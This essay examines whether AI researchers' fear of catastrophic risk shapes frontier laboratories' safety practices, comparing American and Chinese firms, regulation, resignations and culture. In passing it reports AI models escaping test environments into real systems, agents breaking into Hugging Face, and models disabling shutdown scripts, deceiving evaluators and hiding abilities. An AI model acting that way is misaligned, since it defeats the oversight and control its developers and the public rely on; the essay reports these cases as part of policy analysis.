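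The companies' leaders took positions at about the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. It also reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the letter, arguing that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was the greater danger. In September, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed pacing after Amodei's essay (Ronacher, *P(doom)*, 2026).

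| Company | Leader's position in 2026 | Staff who signed | AI Safety Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: capabilities must improve more slowly | 533 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Altman: the industry needs to pace itself as models improve | 330 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: create a body that can slow the industry | 191 (all of Google) | 2.01 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: talk of doom is more dangerous | 62 | 1.32 |
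| xAI | Musk: in favour of pacing | 17 at most | 0.65 |

The five companies rank in the same order by number of signers as they do on the safety index. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 120. This is the best evidence that belief and practice go together, and it comes from laboratories in a single country.

The counts are not adjusted for the number of people each company employs. Google is far larger than Anthropic, so adjusting for size would widen the gap between them, but it could change the order further down. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which made signing easy for their staff, while people at Meta had to contradict their chief executive to sign. Signers could stay anonymous, and 267 did, but anonymity would not help someone who never heard about the letter because few colleagues were discussing it.

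The association also does not show which came first. A company's safety practices may attract researchers who already fear catastrophe, because they may choose to work for the company that seems most careful. The companies with the most signers also had the most capable models, and some critics in the industry suspected that the leaders wanted to use regulation to change the rules of competition.

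An earlier count of signatures shows a similar pattern. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, and none from Meta or xAI. However, the institute recorded these signatures as an indicator for its safety index, so its grades for practice may already include a measure of belief. A correlation between the two would then be partly circular.

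No senior executive of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed that statement. Nine months later, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the pacing letter. Their signatures are some evidence that researchers' worries reach the people in charge, or that those people share them. The difference may also have arisen because a ban on superintelligence would end the companies' main project, while the letter required almost nothing of its signers.

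Even a senior researcher's beliefs may not affect a company's practice if the person who controls the company doesn't share them, as at Meta. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote beside his signature that AI close to surpassing the best people would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

### Elon Musk and xAI

xAI has the lowest index score of the five American companies, although its founder, Musk, has warned about AI for about a decade. He backed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and founded xAI the same year. His case is hard to reconcile with the view that a leader's fear makes a company careful.

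The company's military work is also hard to reconcile with Musk's earlier views. ArcaMax carried a report that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in a secretive Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms. Musk had previously joined others in arguing against making "new tools for killing people".

One explanation is that Musk's warnings were never sincere and served mainly to slow rivals such as OpenAI, which he has sued, though he was warning about AI long before he had an AI company to protect. Another is that he thinks an AI designed to seek the truth will be safe by nature, as he has said of xAI's models. He could then sincerely fear other companies' AI and see little need for tests and safety teams at his own. A third is that xAI started years after its rivals and put catching up first.

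xAI's failure to answer the questionnaire may explain part of its low score, but not the gaps in its published framework. Whichever of these explanations is right, Musk's fear of AI would have been a poor predictor of xAI's behavior, and a worse one than how few of its staff signed the letter.

### Chinese laboratories

In China, leaders' statements match practice even less well. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The heads of the other seven companies the Future of Life Institute checked did not. Yet Z.ai's index score is almost the same as that of Alibaba, whose chief executive describes superintelligence mainly as beneficial.

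Tencent is also surprising, but in the opposite direction. Its chief scientist sounds unworried about self-improving AI, yet the company published the detailed safety report on Hy4.

Staff beliefs might predict safety practice in China better than leaders' statements do, as they seem to in the United States. Employees of US companies addressed the pacing letter to the US government, so it provides no evidence about staff in China. Anyone could sign the October 2025 statement, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba had done so when the institute checked. Few people at any company signed it, though, so the missing signatures are weak evidence of what the thousands of employees at those two companies think.

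### What one company can do alone

A chief executive who worries about catastrophic risk may still be unable to do much about it. The signers of the pacing letter wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they cooperated.

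Greater fear of catastrophe may do little to change what a laboratory does. To take some invented figures, suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if every laboratory races, 19% if only their own slows down, and 5% if all of them do. If the company slowed down alone, it would lose its lead and reduce the risk by one percentage point, whereas a slowdown by every laboratory would reduce it by 15. If the executive were twice as worried and doubled all three figures, slowing down alone would still remove only two points. What a chief executive does therefore depends heavily on how much of the risk they think their own company could prevent.

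This is close to what Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause alone. It also means that two equally worried leaders could behave very differently if only one expected rivals to follow.

Companies can still do some things alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that outside evaluators had begun working with the company. He also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model for research to make future models more capable.

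In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that it would take six more generations of Claude to go from the start of runaway self-improvement to a critical level of ability. The six waiting periods would then total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic could continue the same research with its previous model. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

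Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step". It is still useful evidence because it shows how much time one of the industry's most worried chief executives was willing to give up alone, which was two weeks per model.

The usual measures of safety practice can easily miss an action. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei's essay disclosed a training delay. A delay adds nothing to a count of published test results, and outsiders would not have known about this one if Amodei had not written about it. If a Chinese company held back a model for two weeks without announcing it, these measures would not record the delay.

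### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and say it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first".

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges that CAIS made when it announced the statement:

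- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers hold different beliefs about catastrophe. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who has campaigned on the danger for years, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the AI Impacts survey's focus on doom, also signed. They share the view that Anthropic does not behave as its warnings imply it should.

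Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and another signer, makes that argument at more length in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing under the username So8res (2026). He admits he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology in the hope of doing it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He also accuses Amodei of sounding less worried when it matters. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

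Ronacher, relying on Wikipedia, attributes a higher estimate to Amodei, a 10% to 25% chance of something bad happening. The phrase "not all that high" is consistent with a 10% chance, but few people would use it for a 10% chance of everyone dying, so Amodei may have had a milder outcome or a narrower question in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had warned against "doomerism", meaning both treating disaster as inevitable and thinking about it in a quasi-religious way.

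Amodei had given the best case for the company a month before the statement, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and compares the two men's lists.

| Calvin's evidence against Anthropic | Amodei's evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house chip team | Support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular |
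| Heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research | Strict filters against biological weapons |
| A safety policy without unilateral commitments to stop | A delay to its Mythos model |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfigured test | No sales to companies based in China |
| A draft bill that would override many state laws | A gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

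Amodei argued that his examples had cost Anthropic a lot of money and outweighed Calvin's. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility, and called the chips and computing deals ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

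The two sides agree on more of the facts than they seem to. Anthropic does race, and Amodei's strategy depends on it because he thinks a careful company influences the others most when it leads. Tegmark's institute gave Anthropic its highest grade, which was only a C+, so a person could consistently call Anthropic both the safest frontier laboratory and unsafe.

The choices that hurt Anthropic's business are better evidence of belief than Amodei's essays, because an insincere company would have less reason to make them. Filters on biological content annoy paying customers, and refusing Chinese companies gives up revenue. But nothing on Amodei's list required Anthropic to stop building frontier models, so fear seems to have influenced how the company builds AI much more than its decision to build it.

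Another critic unintentionally supports the same conclusion. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, criticizes Anthropic for concentrating on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglecting harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, belief in catastrophic risk changed what the company worked on.

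### Over time

If belief leads to practice, laboratories should become more careful after researchers become more worried. The longest series on researchers' concern comes from the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research "more" or "much more" priority than it had at the time rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

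| Year | Wanted more priority for safety research | Practice at Western frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | No frontier safety frameworks |
| 2022 | 68% | No frontier safety frameworks |
| 2023 | 70% | Anthropic publishes the first framework in September |
| 2025 | No comparable survey | Frameworks at all the leading American laboratories |
| 2026 | No comparable survey | Several weaken their promises to pause, and outside evaluators start work with Anthropic |

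Belief rose before practice changed, as the inference predicts, but the timing fits only loosely. Support rose by 19 points before any framework existed and by only two points during the period when the first one appeared. The two-point rise could be due to chance, because sampling error in the 2022 survey was at least 1.7 points.

The early rise is also less certain than it seems. Zhang and colleagues put support at 47% in 2016 and found 68% in 2019, which would mean that most of the change had happened within three years. However, they defined safety research more broadly than the 2016 survey did, and they warn that this may explain some of the increase.

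The trend is harder to interpret because the question asks whether safety should have more priority than it has now. A researcher who always wants safety to receive 10% of research spending would answer "more" when it gets 2% and "about the same" when it gets 10%. If safety work grew between 2016 and 2023, as it probably did, a rising share of people who wanted more of it would understate how far opinion had moved. A future fall in support could likewise mean that laboratories had improved.

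The largest problem is that the survey data and the record of laboratory practice hardly overlap in time. The last survey took place in October 2023, one month after the first framework. Nobody has repeated the question in the period when laboratories wrote and then weakened their frameworks.

Open letters give a rough idea of how beliefs changed after 2023. 虎嗅网 notes that no core figures from the leading companies joined Musk and others in calling for a pause that year. In 2026, more than a thousand of those companies' employees asked for a way to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By September 2026, he had become convinced that capabilities needed to advance more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

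Practice did not move steadily in the same direction as belief. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, weeks after Amodei published a long essay warning of catastrophic risk. That summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, without needing a long campaign by worried staff. The incidents probably changed belief and practice at the same time.

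### From staff to firm

Researchers can also put pressure on a company directly, by objecting or by leaving. Zhang and colleagues asked the 2019 respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to work on a military use of AI that they opposed. Among opponents of work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the work themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and less than 1% said they would do nothing. Of everyone asked, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online.

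The survey had no question about what people would do about a model that might escape human control, so the 31% does not measure the share who would resign over catastrophic risk. Weapons are also easier to protest because their purpose is obvious, whereas a researcher who objects to a dangerous model has to persuade colleagues that the danger exists.

The survey's question about publication is closer to ordinary safety practice. About 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should discuss the possible harms of work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have more priority, were significantly more likely to agree. This link is between individuals' answers, so the ecological fallacy can't arise. But both answers are opinions, and it is much easier to support such a policy than to delay one's own paper.

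Employee protest has changed a company's behaviour at least once. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US military, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. Among the 2019 respondents, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

That victory did not last. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. No company has reported losing close to a third of its researchers as a result. The comparison is imperfect, since most defence work does not involve autonomous weapons and most of the 2019 respondents were academics. Still, people tend to overestimate in surveys what they would sacrifice for a principle,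 and companies have little reason to change if nobody carries out a threat to resign.

Some researchers left over safety in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

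By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he led the writing of its safety reports. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended such departures more generally in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

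### Whether departures weaken the link

Resignations can change a laboratory's safety practice without changing the average belief among the country's researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 40 of them very worried, and ten of the worried ones resign. The worried share of its staff falls from 40% to 33%. If the ten take university jobs and keep publishing, a survey of the country's researchers will still count them, so the national average will not change, even though the laboratory has lost some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

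Which people leave a lab may matter more than how many leave. Robinson led the work on the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. If his successors write less candid reports, outsiders could rate the company's safety practice lower even if its testing stays the same.

Departures have a different effect when people move to another laboratory. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start what they presented as a more safety-minded company, and it now has both the most signers of the pacing letter and the highest safety score. When worried researchers move to more careful companies, the association between belief and practice across laboratories gets stronger. The industry as a whole may not become safer, since the companies they leave may become less careful.

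Amodei thinks this sorting does make other companies safer. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei obviously benefits if people believe this, and he gives no figures. But the mechanism is plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and employers compete hard for them.

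If worried researchers followed Bengio's advice and left every frontier company, that competition would weaken greatly, because laboratories would have no reason to adopt practices to attract people who won't work for any of them. The staff who remained would also be less worried on average, so surveys of the country's researchers would become an even worse guide to what its laboratories do. Bengio's advice could still work if so many people left that companies could no longer build their models, but that has not happened. More than 500 people at Anthropic signed the pacing letter, while there were few publicly known resignations over safety in 2026.

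People who leave AI companies can also influence them from outside. The day after Coxon's announcement, US senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Such a law would bind every American laboratory, including those whose remaining staff see no danger.

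## Institutional and cultural explanations

Regulators, customers and competitors can push a laboratory to test its models and publish the results. If such pressures explain most of the gap between Chinese and American laboratories, researchers' beliefs may explain little of it.

### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must assess the *anquan* (safety or security) of any service that could influence public opinion and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, a step known as filing. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company does not have to file a model that only its own staff use.

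The tests behind a filing follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risk in what a model produces:

- eight that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
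- seven violations of other people's rights, such as harm to their health, reputation or privacy
- two that matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine, where an answer could be badly wrong or of no use

A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so that a company cannot pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

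A pass rate makes sense for harms that add up, such as insults, but it is a poor test for catastrophic risk, because a single answer could be enough to help someone make a weapon. If a bank of 2,000 questions included the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%.

The standard also covers a model's outputs, while Western tests for dangerous abilities measure what it can do. A model that is able to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so would pass the Chinese test. That may be good enough for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals and gain access to all the information it contains.

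The standard requires companies to show users what a service is for, its limitations, which models it uses and what personal data it collects, but not to publish their test results. A Chinese company can therefore meet the standard and still count as having no safety disclosure.

Chinese rule-makers know about the dangers that the standard leaves out. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide their real abilities. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. Officials issued the framework on 14 September at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Foreign Ministry dismissed "threat narratives"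 about AI the same day.

The framework is guidance, so a company does not fail a filing test for ignoring it. It calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also says that China should study common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that TC260 does not think they have been worked out yet. Its concern about loss of control is not entirely new. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the previous edition already reflected growing worry about it. The Carnegie Endowment found that, as of June 2025, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes did not appear set up to test frontier models independently.

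### What the European Union and California require

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to assess each of these models for four specified dangers, normally with help from outside evaluators, and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model is released.

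California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose their own tests. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than human extinction. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help worried researchers influence their companies.

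| | Chinese filing and standard | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million |
| Laboratories test for | 31 kinds of content | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risk, by methods they choose |
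| Passing level | 90% of sampled answers | Company's own risk tiers | Company's own thresholds |
| The state receives | A safety assessment at filing | A full report on each model | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents |
| The public receives | The service's purpose, limits and use of data | Summaries, where these help to reduce the risk | The framework, and a summary of results for each new model |

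China's rules have companies send test results to the state and not to the public, and the European code works in much the same way. Only California makes publication the main requirement. The three sets of rules differ more in what companies have to look for than in who receives the results.

The size thresholds in the Western rules may also exempt laboratories that are short of chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained its V3 model, from December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models have probably needed more, but a company that gets good results from little computing power can reach the frontier later than its rivals and still face fewer rules.

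### How well law explains the differences

If law is the main cause of differences in safety practice between countries, we would expect laboratories to test for the risks named in their own country's laws, publish little more than those laws require, and change their practices soon after the laws change.

The content of Chinese testing fits an institutional explanation well. Chinese companies do best in the areas closest to what their regulator checks, such as current harms and what AI agents say, and worst on catastrophic risk. American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

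AI testing in China may soon change. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Beijing shifted its attention in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. If law drives practice, Chinese companies should soon publish or file many more tests of agents, including companies whose leaders seem unworried about AI risk.

European practice does not fit an explanation based on regulation. Mistral, the only large European developer in the AI Safety Index, agreed to sign the EU code but has the lowest score of the nine companies. It may improve once regulators start to enforce the European rules, which are still new. But Anthropic, Meta and xAI have very different scores even though they share a country and mostly the same laws.

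Timing is another problem for the explanation that companies do safety work in response to laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before SB 53 or the EU code existed. Tencent published its report on Hy4 while China's AI law was still only planned. Companies can act early because they expect a law or hope to shape it, but if any safety work done before a law counts as a response to it, timing can't be evidence against the explanation.

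Laboratories also help to shape the rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and 01.AI helped to draft the Chinese standard, and Anthropic supported SB 53. Law and practice may therefore agree partly because companies proposed rules they already followed. In California, the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders may even have affected practice at other companies, since Anthropic, whose leaders are worried about the risks, helped to pass a law that now applies to its less worried competitors.

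Law is a better explanation of what Chinese laboratories test for than of why they disclose so little. The standard sets only a minimum for disclosure, and a Chinese company can publish much more, as Tencent did with its 81 pages.

### Distance from the frontier

A company several months behind the leaders has some reason to test less. Other people already have access to stronger models, so its own model may add little to the danger, and it can see what has gone wrong elsewhere. If this explanation is right, Chinese laboratories should become more careful as they catch up, whatever their researchers believe about catastrophic risk.

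Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 fit that prediction. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. Both steps make more sense for a company that thinks its model could do damage that existing models cannot. They also make the models less attractive to some users.

But it is hard to show that Chinese disclosure rose because the models became stronger. The published account of SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure gives no yearly breakdown for 2021 to mid-September 2026, so the figure can't be used to check whether disclosure rose with model ability. The new disclosures also coincided with tighter rules and the Hugging Face break-in.

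The order in which Chinese companies acted is more informative and does not favour this explanation. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai made the leading open-weight models in October, but Tencent published the detailed report. DeepSeek had more capable models than Alibaba but scored lower on the safety index. Capability and safety practice match much better among American companies, but those with the strongest models also have the most worried staff, so the American figures cannot separate the effect of being at the frontier from the effect of belief.

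A country's distance from the frontier of AI development may also influence its researchers' beliefs. Zilan Qian, in an essay quoted by Thompson, suggests that people in each country base their picture of AI's future on what the country already has. That would explain why researchers in China, which has fewer chips and a strong robotics industry, tend to expect slower progress than Americans do. A researcher who expects slow progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, and a company short of chips has fewer to use for testing. Fear and testing could therefore be correlated without either affecting the other.

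### Open models and customers

Chinese developers have promoted open-weight release partly on safety grounds, arguing that security teams can inspect the models, modify them and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in. Open release also lets a company with few chips win users abroad, because the users run the models on their own computers.

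The Chinese framework favors neither open nor closed models. TC260 writes that users of closed models cannot easily check safety rules that the vendor designed alone, and that users of open models can remove the safeguards, while the developer has no way to repair every copy. Because the developer of a closed model can release it cautiously, watch how people use it and tighten the filters later, while the developer of an open model has to find problems before release, one would expect a careful company to test open models more thoroughly. Most Chinese disclosures have not followed that pattern, and the benefits of openness do not easily excuse this.

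Customers could lead more Chinese companies to publish safety reports. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Trump administration was considering new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models. A bank that had to disclose its use of a Chinese model would probably want a safety report for that model. If customers are the main reason companies publish, the first Chinese companies to do so should be those with the most foreign business, and they should publish in English. Z.ai's reply to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is consistent with this prediction. Tencent's report is less consistent with it, because most of Tencent's business is in China.

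### Whether American warnings serve commercial interests

Commercial interest might also explain what people say about risk. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their lead. A licence, an audit or a limit on open release would be a relatively small burden for a large closed laboratory and could shut out a cheaper competitor. Dario Amodei's September proposal for pacing came with continued support for controls on chip exports to China. Some analysts already regard those controls as a slowdown that only China has to accept.

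The usual reply is that the warnings predate the interests. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk was giving similar warnings at the time. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, although no company then sold anything like today's chatbots or faced a threat from Chinese competition. The median was still 5% in the 2023 survey.

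In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was no higher among people in industry than among academics, although only people in industry would profit much from rules that kept competitors out. Commercial interest therefore does not explain well why researchers worry.

Commercial interest explains which remedies companies recommend, and when, better than it explains why their leaders worry about AI. Altman's 2015 post shows that he worried before he had a laboratory, but it doesn't show that any particular bill he supports now is the best way to reduce the danger. A person can sincerely fear AI and also notice that one response to it would help their company.

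Reassurances about AI risk invite the same suspicion. Meta has released many open-weight models, and Mark Zuckerberg says that talk of doom is the greater danger. Chinese companies that depend on open release have a similar interest in describing it as safe. Almost everyone in the industry has a financial motive, so that alone is not a reason to dismiss a statement.

### Policies that do not reach the work

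In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a theory of why organisations write policies they do not follow. They argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt formal procedures partly because other people expect respectable organisations to have them. If the procedures do not suit the work, managers keep them for outsiders and let staff carry on much as before, which is known as decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as people avoid checking too closely.

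xAI's safety framework looks like a case of this. By the time xAI published the final version in August 2025, investors, governments and customers expected a frontier laboratory to have one. Because its thresholds are not tied to release decisions, an engineer could ship a model without ever having to consult the framework.

The theory also predicts that a decoupled organisation will avoid inspection, because an inspector might notice the gap between its policies and its practice. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026 and did not take part in METR's study of how companies use AI agents internally. Both facts fit the prediction, though a young company might also skip these exercises to save time. The theory would be less plausible if xAI invited outside inspection or delayed a model because of its own thresholds.

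Anthropic is harder to classify. It publishes lists of its own failures and gave METR a private version of its risk report, which organisations protecting a ceremonial policy don't typically do. Yet METR's reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A policy can affect much of a company's work and still describe some of it too favourably.

Some Chinese companies seem to do more safety work than they publicly promise. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing a framework that required it to. Meyer and Rowan's theory is less useful for explaining this, because it is mostly about organisations that promise more than they do. DeepSeek may not have published a framework because its main audience is a regulator that has not yet asked for one.

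### Policies that spread by imitation

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same line of work become alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state or anyone else an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because people who do not know what works tend to copy whoever looks successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together and carry the same ideas about good practice from job to job.

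All three could have contributed to Tencent's report on Hy4. The report is a "system card", a format that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in March 2023 and that other American laboratories then made standard. Nobody knows exactly what a good safety report should contain, so copying the market leaders is a sensible way to begin. Beijing had announced plans for legislation, and such plans are a form of coercion even before the law exists. Tencent could also draw on a growing group of specialists in this work.

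Those specialists have ties across the Pacific. Maxwell reports that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed its technical staff. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory, linked to Fudan University, that tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic ingredients of a loss of control. People like these can carry methods from one company to another even if most engineers at both think extinction is unlikely.

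If laboratories imitate one another, safety practices should spread in waves, and the documents should look alike and often repeat the leaders' mistakes. Frontier safety frameworks fit this pattern well, since the leading American laboratories adopted them in one wave and weakened them in another. Researchers' beliefs could explain this only if they had changed at the same times, and there is no sign that researchers became less afraid when the laboratories weakened their frameworks.

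Imitation is a weaker explanation for the first companies to adopt a policy. Anthropic had nobody to copy in 2023. Tencent also went beyond copying the format when it included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which cost money and could have produced embarrassing results. A copied policy can also begin to affect practice, because the people a company hires to fill in system cards might object when a model does badly.

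### Nature and apocalypse

The most popular explanation in general discussion is cultural. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported the claim that Chinese tradition leads people to see AI as part of nature, while Western tradition leads people to expect an apocalypse. If so, Western engineers would fear a machine that rebels against its maker, and Chinese engineers would expect to live alongside it.

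In *What's left for us after AI?*, the commentator Bertrand (2026) argues that Western thought treats intelligence as what makes people human, so a more intelligent machine threatens to replace them. Bertrand argues that Chinese thought never gave intelligence this central role, so people in China are less anxious about such a machine.

Other versions depend on more recent influences. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by science fiction they read when young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by friendly superintelligences. Those books are utopian, so the culture that supposedly expects an apocalypse also produced a very attractive picture of life with AI. An explanation that fits both Western hope and Western fear does little to predict which of the two researchers will feel.

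The claim clearly predicts that Chinese researchers should be less afraid of catastrophe than Western ones. Surveys of researchers provide weak evidence of the opposite, whereas a deep cultural difference should have produced at least a small effect in the predicted direction.

Some Chinese philosophers also sound alarmed. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whom Bertrand presents as one of China's most original thinkers on AI, argues that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Liu Yongmou of Renmin University has a very different outlook, but he was an expert adviser on *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) on how risks change in an age of superintelligence.

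### What surveys say about culture

The best direct test is *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), by Xiao Ge, Chunchen Xu and colleagues. They asked people in China and two groups of Americans to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more willing to let AI influence people.

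This supports part of the cultural claim. If Chinese engineers share these preferences, they may be less inclined to build systems that never act without permission. But the respondents were describing AI they would like to have, and a person can want a companionable AI at home and still want a laboratory to contain a dangerous model. Official Chinese language also puts human control first.

The study also included African Americans, whose answers resembled the European Americans' in some ways and the Chinese respondents' in others, so "Western culture" did not describe even the American respondents as a group.

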